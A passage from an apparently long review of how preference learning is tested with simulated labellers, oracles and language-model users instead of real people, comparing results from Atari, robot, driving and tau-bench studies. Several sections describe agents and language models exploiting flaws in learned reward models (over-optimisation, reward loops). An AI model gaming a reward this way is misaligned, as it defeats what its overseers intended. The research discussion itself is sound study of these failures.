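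A wrong β often only rescales the learned reward. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), the simulated people have a β of 20 and the learner assumes a β of 1. With enough data, and nothing else limiting their size, the learned rewards would be 20 times too large. The scale matters when training weighs the reward against something else, such as the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point. Making the rewards 20 times larger has the same effect as making that penalty 20 times smaller.

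### Testing a learner on its own assumptions

When B-Pref's softmax labeller answers the questions, the same formula generates the choices and interprets them. Researchers who work on inverse problems call this an "inverse crime". In an inverse problem, they work backwards from measurements to their cause, as when a scanner reconstructs an image of an organ from signals recorded outside the body. David Colton and Rainer Kress, in a textbook on wave scattering, applied the term to using one model both to create artificial measurements and to reconstruct the cause from them. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) quotes their advice that the program that creates the data should have "no connection" to the one that interprets them.

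The test can make a method look better than it is. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) notes that an inverse crime may artificially lower a method's error. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020), a paper on asteroid shapes, warns of overconfident solutions and exaggerated resolution. It adds that the noise must also differ from the learner's assumptions, which matters most for preference learning. Generating answers with a β of 20 and interpreting them with a β of 1 changes the scale of the noise but not its form.

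A matched test is still worth running. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a guide to imaging with electrical currents, calls it a natural first test, to be followed by one with an independent model. If a learner can't recover a known reward function from data that fit its assumptions, the program may contain a mistake, there may be too few answers, or the answers may not determine the reward. A matched test can also show how many answers a method needs under ideal conditions.

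Wirgin argues that matched tests can expose ambiguity. If a wave of a single frequency bounces off a flat mirror, the reflection is consistent with infinitely many mirror positions, each half a wavelength from the next. A matched analysis reveals this and shows that a second frequency helps to identify the true position. Knox and colleagues similarly assume that the labeller and the learner follow the same model, and prove that in some tasks, noiseless preferences based on summed reward can't identify the best behaviour.

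Knox and colleagues also trained each preference model on data it had generated itself, using 100 random versions of their delivery game. The regret model produced near-optimal behaviour more often at every dataset size. They present this as a test of how well each model could do if people followed it perfectly, and they tested human answers separately.

Another defence is that a matched test can still compare methods fairly. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) acknowledges that it arguably commits an inverse crime, but expects its ranking of methods to hold under other conditions. The ranking did hold when its experiments varied the blur in the test images. In preference learning, the ranking sometimes changes, as it did for RIME and RUNE when the errors followed a different pattern.

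### What a mismatched test can show

A mismatched test generates data in a way that the learner doesn't assume. For example, *AdjointFlow* (2026), a method for reconstructing objects from scattered waves, is trained on simulations from one numerical scheme and tested on measurements simulated with less accurate schemes.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, similarly simulated labellers who preferred segments with lower regret, while the learner assumed they judged by summed reward. The learner then estimates how much worse each action is than the best one available, and mistakes this for the reward. For example, if every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, the learner's ideal estimate is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away from it. An agent that maximises these numbers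 still goes straight to the goal, which may help explain why assuming summed reward often works.

Errors in the estimates can ruin this. If all of them are too high by 1.5, a step forwards gains 1.5 and a step back loses 0.5, so the agent can collect reward forever by walking back and forth. Comparisons between equally long segments can't rule out such an error, because it doesn't change the predicted choices. Knox and colleagues conclude that the wrong assumption does little harm if the learner avoids this problem. A matched test with summed-reward labellers could have revealed that the comparisons leave a constant undetermined, but it couldn't have shown what happens when people judge by regret.

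The example with three options shows what we could learn from a test whose noise doesn't match the learner's assumptions. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 2 and 3, and a Bradley-Terry learner with β = 1 gets unlimited answers, spread equally over the three pairs.

| Labeller | Learned rewards for A, B, C | Learner's choice: B, or an even chance of A or C |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0, 2, 3 | B |
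| Gaussian noise of the same size | 0, 1.9, 2.8 | B |
| Softmax, β = 1, with 10% random answers | 0, 1.6, 2.4 | B |
| Oracle with 10% flips | 0, 1.6, 3.3 | No preference |
| Difference between A and B hard to see | 0, 1, 3 | The gamble |

The learner ranks the options correctly in every row, so a test that scored only the ranking would reveal no errors. The choice between B and the gamble separates harmless mismatches from harmful ones. In a larger experiment, the labellers should have the same overall error rate, so that only the pattern of their errors differs, and the learner should face risky choices as well as certain ones. The experimenter would still need data from people to determine which differences are hard to see.

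## Experiments that set simulated labellers against real people

Several research groups have trained the same learner once on people's answers and once on a program's, then compared the resulting agents. In nearly all of these experiments, the program was an oracle that never made mistakes, so they test how well an error-free labeller can stand in for people. The learner uses the softmax rule to interpret both sets of answers, but the oracle doesn't use it to produce them.

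### What a human answer is worth

Christiano and colleagues compared human and oracle answers on eight simulated robot tasks. One agent learned from 700 human answers, and others learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle answers. Human answers ranged from half as useful as oracle answers to equally useful, depending on the task. On seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human answers per game mostly did as well as agents trained on the same number of oracle answers, or slightly worse. They often matched agents trained on 3,300 oracle answers.

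Occasional random mistakes could explain most of this. If a labeller flips a fraction p of two-way answers at random, information theory gives the value of each answer, relative to a reliable one, as

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This comes to 60% when p is 8%, and 50% when p is 11%. Modest error rates therefore seem enough to make human answers look much less efficient, though the formula is only a rough guide because a real learner doesn't use information perfectly.

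Random mistakes can't explain the cases in which people did better than the oracle. On Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, training on human answers worked clearly better than training on the oracle's. The contractors had instructions to put standing upright first and speed second, which helped a robot that couldn't yet walk. The true reward function also had a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. In the racing game Enduro, the agent scores by passing other cars, which it rarely manages by chance, so at first the oracle has little to reward. People gave credit for any progress towards passing a car, a form of reward shaping, which means rewarding steps towards a goal.

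In Qbert, by contrast, the agent trained by people did worse than the one trained by simulated labellers. It never got past the first level, possibly because clips of under two seconds from that game are hard to follow.

Each human result comes from a single run, while the oracle results are averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on the games. One of the paper's authors supplied the human answers for two of the robot tasks. On a third, a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule and the agent's progress became irregular. The overall pattern is probably right, but the result for any one task could easily be due to chance.

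### Random mistakes and different goals

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar comparison on nine games. The agents first imitated an expert player, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. Labels from people led to similar results to the oracle's labels on most games, better results only on Beamrider, and clearly worse results on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

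Human answers no longer had an advantage over oracle answers in Enduro. Trained on oracle answers without any demonstrations, the newer learning algorithm scored 1,600, whereas the 2017 algorithm had scored 0. The human advantage in the earlier experiment therefore depended on an agent that needed the extra help.

Ibarz and colleagues wanted to know why people did worse on the other three games. An agent trained on simulated or human answers can fail because the reward model doesn't fit the answers, or because the agent doesn't maximise the learned reward. An agent trained on human answers can also fail because the labellers make mistakes or want something other than a high score.

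To rule out a poor fit by the reward model, the researchers plotted the learned reward against the game score. With oracle answers, the two lined up reasonably well in most games, so the model could learn what it needed to. They then estimated the effect of mistakes by randomly flipping some of the oracle's answers. Flips at the contractors' error rate, between 5% and 10%, did little harm in most games, but even a few wrong answers hurt the agent badly in Montezuma's Revenge.

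The main remaining explanation for Breakout and Pong was a difference in goals, and the contractors' answers supported it. They cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball and collect an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game score doesn't, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This is reward shaping again, but here it trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour.

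The method is sensible, but flipping answers at random only tests the effect of random mistakes. It doesn't rule out a larger effect from patterned ones, and the tests of RIME showed that the same number of wrong answers can do much more damage when they follow a pattern. Ibarz and colleagues also don't explain how they identified mistakes. If they counted every answer that contradicted the game score, their 5–10% figure already includes some answers that reflect a difference in goals.

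The different goal may have come from the experimenters. Ibarz and colleagues gave their contractors instructions similar to those in the 2017 study, whose guide to Breakout begins with hitting the ball with the paddle. Labellers who preferred clips with hits may just have been following instructions. Each clip also lasts only 1.7 seconds, so in Pong a hit is often the only good thing a labeller can see.

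The oracle also answered more often, after every round of training, whereas people answered in batches about every six hours, or roughly every 12 rounds. For the plots of learned reward, Ibarz and colleagues had only one human run to compare with their most successful oracle run.

### People first, then the oracle

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough comparison of people with an oracle. The researchers taught a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. Each agent learned from 1,000 labelled pairs of clips, collected in ten rounds of 100. For the human labels, 50 people judged each pair and the majority answer became the label. These people could also call the clips equal or say they couldn't tell, and the researchers dropped a pair if "cannot tell" won. In all, 2,033 people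 from 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

The scores below are, as in B-Pref, fractions of the reward earned by an agent trained directly on the true reward function.

| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly after the first round | Crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average up to the last round | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
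| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average after the last round | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because both labellers judged the same clips. In later rounds, the agents had learned different behaviour and so produced different clips. Metcalf and colleagues suspect people did better at first because they called many pairs equal, while the oracle never did. In the B-Pref experiments, too, some agents learned more from a labeller that reported ties than from an oracle.

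After the last round, the agents trained for another 310,000 steps without new labels, and those trained by the oracle began to outperform those trained by people. Metcalf and colleagues think people could no longer guide the robot once its behaviour was close to the target, because the differences were too subtle.

Their own data fit this explanation poorly, at least for standing. Agreement between participants, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Elsewhere in the paper, Metcalf and colleagues take this as a sign that the comparisons were getting easier. On the standing task, people called the two clips equal less and less often, yet over the course of training their labels matched the oracle's less often than on the other two tasks, and the final gap was by far the largest.

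Random mistakes are also an unlikely cause, because taking the majority of 50 answers removes most of them. If each person independently had a 60% chance of being right about a pair, the majority would be right about 92% of the time. That leaves something most participants had in common, perhaps a blind spot or a different idea of what good standing looks like. The walking task hints at the second explanation. The robot that learned to "walk" from human labels actually runs, with both feet off the ground at once, and the labellers evidently accepted this.

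The end of labelling could have contributed in another way, because people could no longer correct a reward model that started to reward the wrong thing. The agent could then exploit any remaining flaws, and a reward model trained on human labels may have had more of them than one trained on simulated labels.

### How closely the labels have to match

In the first round, the crowd's label matched the oracle's for 71% of pairs on standing, 75% on walking and 58% on running. Running had the lowest agreement but the smallest difference in score, 1.01 against 0.96. Metcalf and colleagues conclude from this that agents can perform alike even when the labels don't agree closely.

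That result deserves less weight than they give it. The comparison agent is slow to learn to run even from the true reward, so a score near 1 early in training may only mean that no agent could run yet. The match rates are also hard to interpret, because the oracle never calls a tie and so every tie from the crowd counts as a mismatch. A crowd that called 40% of pairs equal and agreed with the oracle on all the rest would have a match rate of only 60%.

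Still, the broader point that agreement is a poor measure of usefulness has other support. Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on the 100 first-round pairs about which the crowd agreed most, on the 100 about which it agreed least, and on 100 chosen at random:

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
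| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Keeping only the clear cases did worse than choosing pairs at random on two of the three tasks. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the groups with the most and the least agreement share 27 pairs. The result still makes sense, because the learner needs close cases to learn which differences are small.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found something similar when they trained people to answer the way a preference model assumes they do. Learning from people trained to judge by regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than learning from untrained people. Training people to add up rewards made their labels fit the summed-reward model better, but the reward functions learned from those labels still performed comparatively poorly.

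### The abstract and the warning

Metcalf and colleagues write in their abstract that their results "justify the use of synthetic labellers to develop and ablate" preference learning methods (ablating a method means removing parts of it to see what gets worse). In the body of the paper, they warn that conclusions drawn from oracle labels "do not directly generalize to human labels". They try to reconcile these claims in their conclusion by saying that results are likely to carry over until the final round of feedback, but may not after that.

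The guarantee ends with the last round, 38% of the way through training, but developers mostly care about the finished agent. Someone who tested only with the oracle would expect a robot that stands almost perfectly, scoring 0.96, but would get one that scores 0.61 with real people as labellers.

The endorsement also goes beyond what the experiment tested. Developing and ablating methods means comparing them, but Metcalf and colleagues trained only one method, with two kinds of labels. Their results don't show whether the oracle would rank two methods as people do. The warning is better supported, but it doesn't settle that question either.

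### Whether the best method stays the best

The largest source of evidence on rankings is *Uni-RLHF* (2024), by Yuan, Hao and colleagues. They paid about 100 people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning to compare clips from existing recordings of simulated robots, games and driving. They then trained agents only on these recordings, using reward models learned from either the people's answers or an oracle's.

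For the robots, they combined three learning algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) with two kinds of reward model. The simpler kind scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. The other, a transformer, takes earlier moments into account and gives some moments more weight than others. The table shows average performance on nine locomotion datasets, where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

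| Method | Oracle labels | Crowd labels | Rank with oracle | Rank with crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3BC, simple | 74.8 | 51.9 | 1 | 5 |
| IQL, simple | 73.7 | 73.3 | 2 | 1 |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 | 3 | 3 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 | 4 | 2 |
| CQL, transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 | 5 | 4 |
| CQL, simple | 50.9 | 50.1 | 6 | 6 |

A developer who relied on the oracle would have picked the method that came fifth out of six with people.

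The results on the other robot tasks are more reassuring. Yuan and colleagues report averages for six methods on three groups of tasks (locomotion, mazes and a robot hand), which gives 15 pairs of methods per group and 45 in all. The oracle is a useful guide here, because crowd labels keep its order in 37 of the pairs and reverse it in only 8: five in locomotion, two in the mazes and one with the hand.

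However, reversals are more common when only the reward model differs. Of the 36 pairs with different learning algorithms, only 4 change order. Of the 9 pairs that differ only in reward model, 4 change order, so the oracle labels predict the order little better than chance. The reward model is the part that learns from the labels, so this is the choice preference learning researchers would most want to test reliably. A few of these reversals involve differences of less than a point, and each score averages only three runs, so the exact count means little. The reversal for TD3BC in locomotion is large, though. The simple reward model leads by 11.5 points with oracle labels and trails by 19.9 with the crowd's.

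Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer suits human answers because it can pick out key events, much as a person does. An oracle adds up every moment with equal weight, so that ability helps less in a test with an oracle.

*Preference Transformer* (2023), which introduced this kind of reward model, had already reported a related problem. On some easy tasks, such as locomotion, the older methods it was compared with did better with labels from a scripted oracle than with labels from people. The paper warns that evaluation with scripted labellers "can generate misleading information" and calls for a new benchmark.

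The same method can come first with human and simulated labels even when the results of the methods below it change. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) proposes a method that skips the reward model. This method had the best average with both human and oracle labels. Its two main rivals both used the transformer reward model. The one with IQL did about as well with either kind of label, but the one with CQL did much worse with the oracle's. In the small human trials of RIME and of residual reward models, the better of the two methods compared was also the better one in simulation.

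Published comparisons may make simulated rankings look more dependable than they are, because researchers often use simulation to decide which methods to test with people. *CRED* (2026), on choosing informative questions for robots, tested three methods with 25 participants. The researchers left out a fourth because it had performed much like one of the others in simulation and they didn't want to tire participants. That was reasonable, but it meant the study couldn't show whether people would have told the two methods apart.

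### Scored by the oracle's own standard

The comparisons on robots and Atari games all score both agents by the true reward function that the oracle uses to compute its answers. They therefore can't distinguish a person who judges badly from one who judges well but wants something else.

Suppose a robot can learn two gaits, and the true reward function measures only speed. A fast, clumsy gait earns 100 and a smooth one earns 85, but everyone who watches them prefers the smooth one. If the learner learns its labellers' preferences perfectly, the agent trained on labels simulated from the reward function will score 100, and the agent trained on human labels will score 85. The experimenter will record a 15% loss from using human labels and will count each human answer that favours the smooth gait as a mistake, even though it accurately reports what the person prefers.

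Under this kind of scoring, people can do better than the oracle only by helping the agent learn, as they did on Ant, not by having a better idea of the task.

Cao and colleagues describe a kind of comparison from their window-opening experiment in which most volunteers preferred the segment with the lower true reward, because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The rewards were on the screen, so misperception is a poor explanation.

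Instructions can create the same conflict. For Reacher, a robot arm that has to stay close to a target, the 2017 guide says that being near for a while and far for a while is worse than staying at an intermediate distance. If the reward falls in proportion to distance, an arm that spends half the clip 2 cm away and half 10 cm away earns as much as one that stays 6 cm away. The oracle would therefore treat the two clips as tied, while a labeller who followed the guide would prefer the one at a steady 6 cm.

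In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts compared robots using a rule of this type, with the height of the robot's centre as a tiebreaker. The researchers counted a choice as a mistake when it disagreed with the true reward. A rule that applies one criterion first and another only in a tie will sometimes disagree with a weighted sum, so an expert could follow the rule carefully and still be marked wrong. The study was too small for the researchers to claim statistical significance.

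One way to avoid the problem is to give people the goal. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), participants taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, and a picture showed them the correct arrangement. If a participant steered the robot towards a different arrangement, the experimenter could count it as an error. Knox and colleagues similarly taught participants the rewards of their delivery game. These designs measure how well people communicate a goal but not how they form one, which may be where people differ most from a program.

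Another is to measure success by an outcome that matters to everybody. In Yuan and colleagues' driving tasks, the true reward function combines eight terms, including 20 points for reaching the goal, a penalty of 40 for a collision and 0.3 off for every time step. They scored the agents by how often they succeeded at the task:

| Driving task | True reward | Oracle labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
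| Cruising | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Left turn at a crossing | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Traffic cutting in | 85% | 81% | 80% |

On the left turn, the agent trained on human labels succeeded more often than even the one trained directly on the reward function. In one recorded case, it stopped and waited behind another car, while the agent trained on the reward function didn't slow down and hit the car. The researchers had adjusted their reward function repeatedly, but labels from people who had never seen it apparently described good driving better, at least for this manoeuvre.

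Experimenters can also ask people to judge the finished agents. Yuan and colleagues did this to assess how human a simulated walker looks, which no reward function measured. They trained an agent to walk with a low, medium or high degree of "humanness" and showed videos of all three walks to five people who didn't know which was which. All five identified the most human-like walk, and four identified the least human-like. *Decomposition and Foresight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with 18 users that compares human and simulated teachers by how they select preferences and how the resulting agents behave.

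A decisive version would combine these ideas by training one agent on people's answers and one on the oracle's, then asking the same people which they prefer, without telling them which is which. If they chose their own agent, its lower score would reflect a different goal, but if they chose the oracle's, their answers would have failed to convey what they wanted. Christiano and colleagues, Ibarz and colleagues, and Metcalf and colleagues report no such test, so it remains unclear how much of the human shortfall in their experiments is error.

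### Why so few experiments use people

Metcalf and colleagues' 280,000 answers would take 230 to 390 hours at three to five seconds each, the pace of the 2017 contractors. Those answers covered one learning method on three tasks with the same robot. Among the smaller studies, *CRED* asked each participant only six questions per task, and the ten experts in the groupwise study spent 21 minutes with each of two tools in a session of about two hours.

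Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, draw on survey research to list problems with human feedback besides its cost. People get tired or distracted, and some pick the first option or keep giving the same answer to finish sooner. They may also misunderstand the task at first and improve with practice, so the quality of their answers changes over time. Motives differ too, for example between a researcher labelling clips for a pet project and a worker paid by the task. At the time of writing, Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how fatigue affects this kind of labelling. They still want simulated labellers to be a core part of testing, because these allow cheap, fair and systematic comparisons, but don't consider them sufficient on their own.

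Researchers can reduce some of these problems, but the remedies change what they are measuring. Yuan and colleagues tested their remedies on the left-turn task, where experts, who were the paper's authors, had labelled 300 segments. Labels became more accurate when workers saw five examples with explanations, and when the researchers discarded the work of people who did badly on a set of pairs the experts had already judged. With both measures, agreement with the experts reached 98%. The filter removes careless workers, but it also removes careful ones who see the task differently, so the crowd's good results come partly from selecting people who think like the researchers.

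For text, it is less clear that the researchers' own view could serve as a standard. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues cite an early experiment on training language models from human preferences, in which labellers picked the best of four pieces of text, so chance agreement would be 25%. The researchers agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries. On a small sample of the questions, the researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time.

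## Language models as simulated users and labellers

An oracle and a softmax labeller both need a true reward for every possible answer, and nobody can write that function down for text. Some researchers therefore use a language model instead, since it can read two answers and pick one. Because the model learned from human writing, it may also have absorbed people's biases and some of their variety, which an experimenter would have to program into a softmax labeller. In the AlpacaFarm experiments of Dubois and colleagues, people preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and the simulated labellers did so 64% of the time. People preferred answers with lists 69% of the time, and the simulated labellers did so 63% of the time.

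Researchers use language models in three roles, and a model that works well in one may work badly in another. A model can label pairs of answers, as people do in ordinary preference learning. It can serve as a "gold" reward model, a fixed network whose scores the experimenter treats as the true reward. Or it can simulate the user in a conversation, writing the user's messages and sometimes rating the assistant.

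### Labelling pairs of answers

Dubois and colleagues collected both human and simulated labels for answers to simple instructions. Their pool of 13 simulated labellers agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time. Another person agreed with that majority 66% of the time, so by this measure a simulated label was about as good as one person's.

Similar agreement with people didn't lead to similar training results. With human labels, the trained models improved for a while and then got worse, even as their scores from the reward model kept rising. This is over-optimisation, which happens when the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, over-optimisation didn't appear, even though that prompt also agreed with people 65% of the time. Someone who relied on those labels would have wrongly concluded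 that generating 1,024 answers and keeping the one with the highest score works much better than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Dubois and colleagues had to add noise to their simulated labels to reproduce the over-optimisation seen with human labels. They replaced half the labels with coin tosses, which flips a quarter of them on average. Using 13 different labellers without the coin tosses didn't produce the effect. They tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels and kept the smallest rate that produced over-optimisation, so the match with human data is partly a result of how they chose the noise.

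A more independent check is how often a single label contradicts the majority of other labels from the same source. The rate was 35% for people, 43% for the noisy pool, 26% for the pool without added noise and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. The rate for people was about midway between the rates for the two versions of the pool, so this check gives little reason to prefer the noisy one.

The noisy labels were also worse for training a model for actual use. People preferred the starting model's answers to those of a reference model 44% of the time. PPO raised this to 55% with human labels and 50% with GPT-4 labels, but with labels from the noisy pool it ended at 43%. Dubois and colleagues conclude that a faithful simulator is better for comparing methods and a consistent one for producing a model.

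The evidence that simulated feedback can be used to compare methods is encouraging but limited. Rankings based on simulated and human feedback had a correlation of 0.98, but those rankings included ready-made models such as GPT-4. Only four methods were trained on both kinds of labels, and they ranked in the same order each time. Two others were never tested with human feedback because they had done badly in simulation.

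### A reward model in place of the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already produced over-optimisation without any noise. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised language models against the smaller models, and tracked the gold-standard model's scores.

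The gold score rose at first and then fell. When the language model generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, the gain in gold score closely follows

gain = d(α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is unrelated to rationality). The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d).

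Over-optimisation therefore requires an imperfect reward model, and noisy labels are just one possible cause of the imperfection. Gao and colleagues found less over-optimisation with larger reward models. Their reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, while those in AlpacaFarm started from a model with 7 billion, which may be why over-optimisation appeared in AlpacaFarm only when the labels were noisy.

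Label noise can still change which remedy for over-optimisation seems to work. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with open models, once with clean labels and once with 25% of them flipped. They trained five reward models and combined their scores. When they selected the best of many answers, averaging the scores prevented over-optimisation with clean labels but not with noisy ones, while using the lowest score prevented it with both.

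Coste and colleagues chose a noise rate of 25% because human annotators often disagree about 25% of the time or more. But two annotators who each make random errors at a rate p disagree on 2p(1 − p) of the pairs, which is 37.5% when p is 25%. An error rate of only about 15% is enough to produce 25% disagreement. The studies Coste and colleagues cite report disagreement between 25% and 40%, so their noise rate is plausible but towards the high end.

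Experiments with a gold model can't test whether the labels reflect what people want, whatever noise is added. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another, in which case a small reward model could learn a large one's preferences more easily than a person's.

### Playing the user

Conversations create a further problem because a user's next message depends on the assistant's last reply. A fixed script can't respond to that reply, as *KnowSim* (2026) points out, so a simulated user has to write each message during the conversation. The simulated users in *KnowSim* also learn as they talk.

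A language model that labels well may still simulate users poorly. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, a language model agreed with human assessors about which passages were relevant. But when it played a user, it wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and its queries almost never found the passages that a real user's queries did.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made the most detailed comparison of this kind. It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an online shop and an airline. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play this role instead, with three people for each of the 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

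Their User-Sim Index runs from 0 to 100 and is the plain average of six scores. Four of them compare behaviour: style of communication, how much information users volunteer and when, how they ask for and give clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. Each of these is an average over several measures, and for one measure the score is

200 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of 7.

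The fifth score measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five difficulty bands, average the gaps in success rate and subtract the result from 100. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of a conversation match those of the person who took part in it.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | UserLM-8B |
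|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 30.8 |
| Sharing information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 67.4 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 62.0 |

The column for people compares groups of participants with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators. UserLM-8B, a small model trained specifically to imitate users, did worse than most of the general-purpose models.

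The transcripts illustrate the low scores for style. When the agent asked for a name and a ZIP code, one participant typed only those. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and apologised for not remembering the order number. When the agent opened the wrong airline booking, a participant twice replied "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised, asked for help and suggested another way to proceed.

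Such cooperative customers make the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulators also rated the experience more favourably. GPT-5.1 rated how human the agent seemed 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and it reported more willingness to use the agent again. However, it judged task completion slightly more strictly than people did.

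More capable models weren't reliably more faithful. Among OpenAI's GPT models, those with a higher general ranking tended to have a higher index, but Zhou and colleagues found no reliable relationship in the other families. Describing human behaviour in the prompt didn't solve the problem either. When they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration after errors, it became less polite, as intended, but expressed doubt twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the 50 tasks tested.

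The index can score simulators too highly because its behavioural scores compare averages. Suppose half of all customers are always polite and the rest never are. A simulator that is polite in every second message would match the average without resembling any single customer. The score for people may also be a little too high. The researchers used GPT-5 to screen out participants who played their roles badly, and in a check it wrongly rejected 6 of 40 acceptable conversations. If those came from unusual people, the remaining participants would look more alike than they should.

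### Hard tasks and different speakers

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, also used τ-bench but recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was both the agent and the simulated customer. The researchers ran each shop task five times and picked three tasks for each possible number of successful runs, from zero to five. Each participant attempted four of these 18 tasks.

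Simulation underestimated the agent's success with American participants on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones. With these participants, the agent succeeded on 30.8% of attempts at the hardest tasks, where every simulated run had failed, but on only 39.0% of attempts at tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

Part of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. If simulated customers succeed at a task 20% of the time in the long run, all five runs will fail about a third of the time, so rerunning the simulation would make the hardest group look easier, even with no people involved. The way tasks were chosen can't explain the shortfall on moderate tasks, where people did much worse than both the 60% and the overall average, but that result comes from only three tasks.

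On average, these findings show error in the same direction as those of Zhou and colleagues, who found simulated customers too easy to serve. Across the 18 tasks, the agent's average success rate was 50.0% in simulation and 45.2% with Americans. Simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks, which seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding, but this only partly offset the overestimates on other tasks.

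The average error also depends on which people the simulation is meant to represent. With White Americans who mostly speak Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, so errors at different levels cancelled out and the average error was almost zero. The overestimate came from Black participants who mostly speak African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent succeeded only 39.4% of the time. The table compares groups aged 18 to 34, with about 40 people in each. The middle column is the average gap, in percentage points, between simulated and human success across the six levels.

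| Participants | Average gap | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| US, African American English | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |

The simulation fitted speakers of African American and Indian English worst. The differences in success between countries could easily be due to chance, but the difference between speakers of Standard American English and African American English is much less likely to be, and it grows with age. Among people aged 55 and over, success was 52.1% for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% for speakers of African American English, of whom there were only 22.

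When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, the average gap shrank for African American, Indian and Kenyan participants but grew for Nigerians and for speakers of Standard American English.

Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. In a sample of 45 failed conversations of each kind, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of those with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. People more often misunderstood the task or left part of it out. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's own mistakes and too little on helping it deal with confused customers.

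### What carries over to learning rewards

Both τ-bench studies test how well an agent performs, and neither trains a reward model. Each tested only one agent with human users, so they can't show whether simulated users would rank several agents or training methods in the same order as people would. Some of their findings probably still apply to preference learning.

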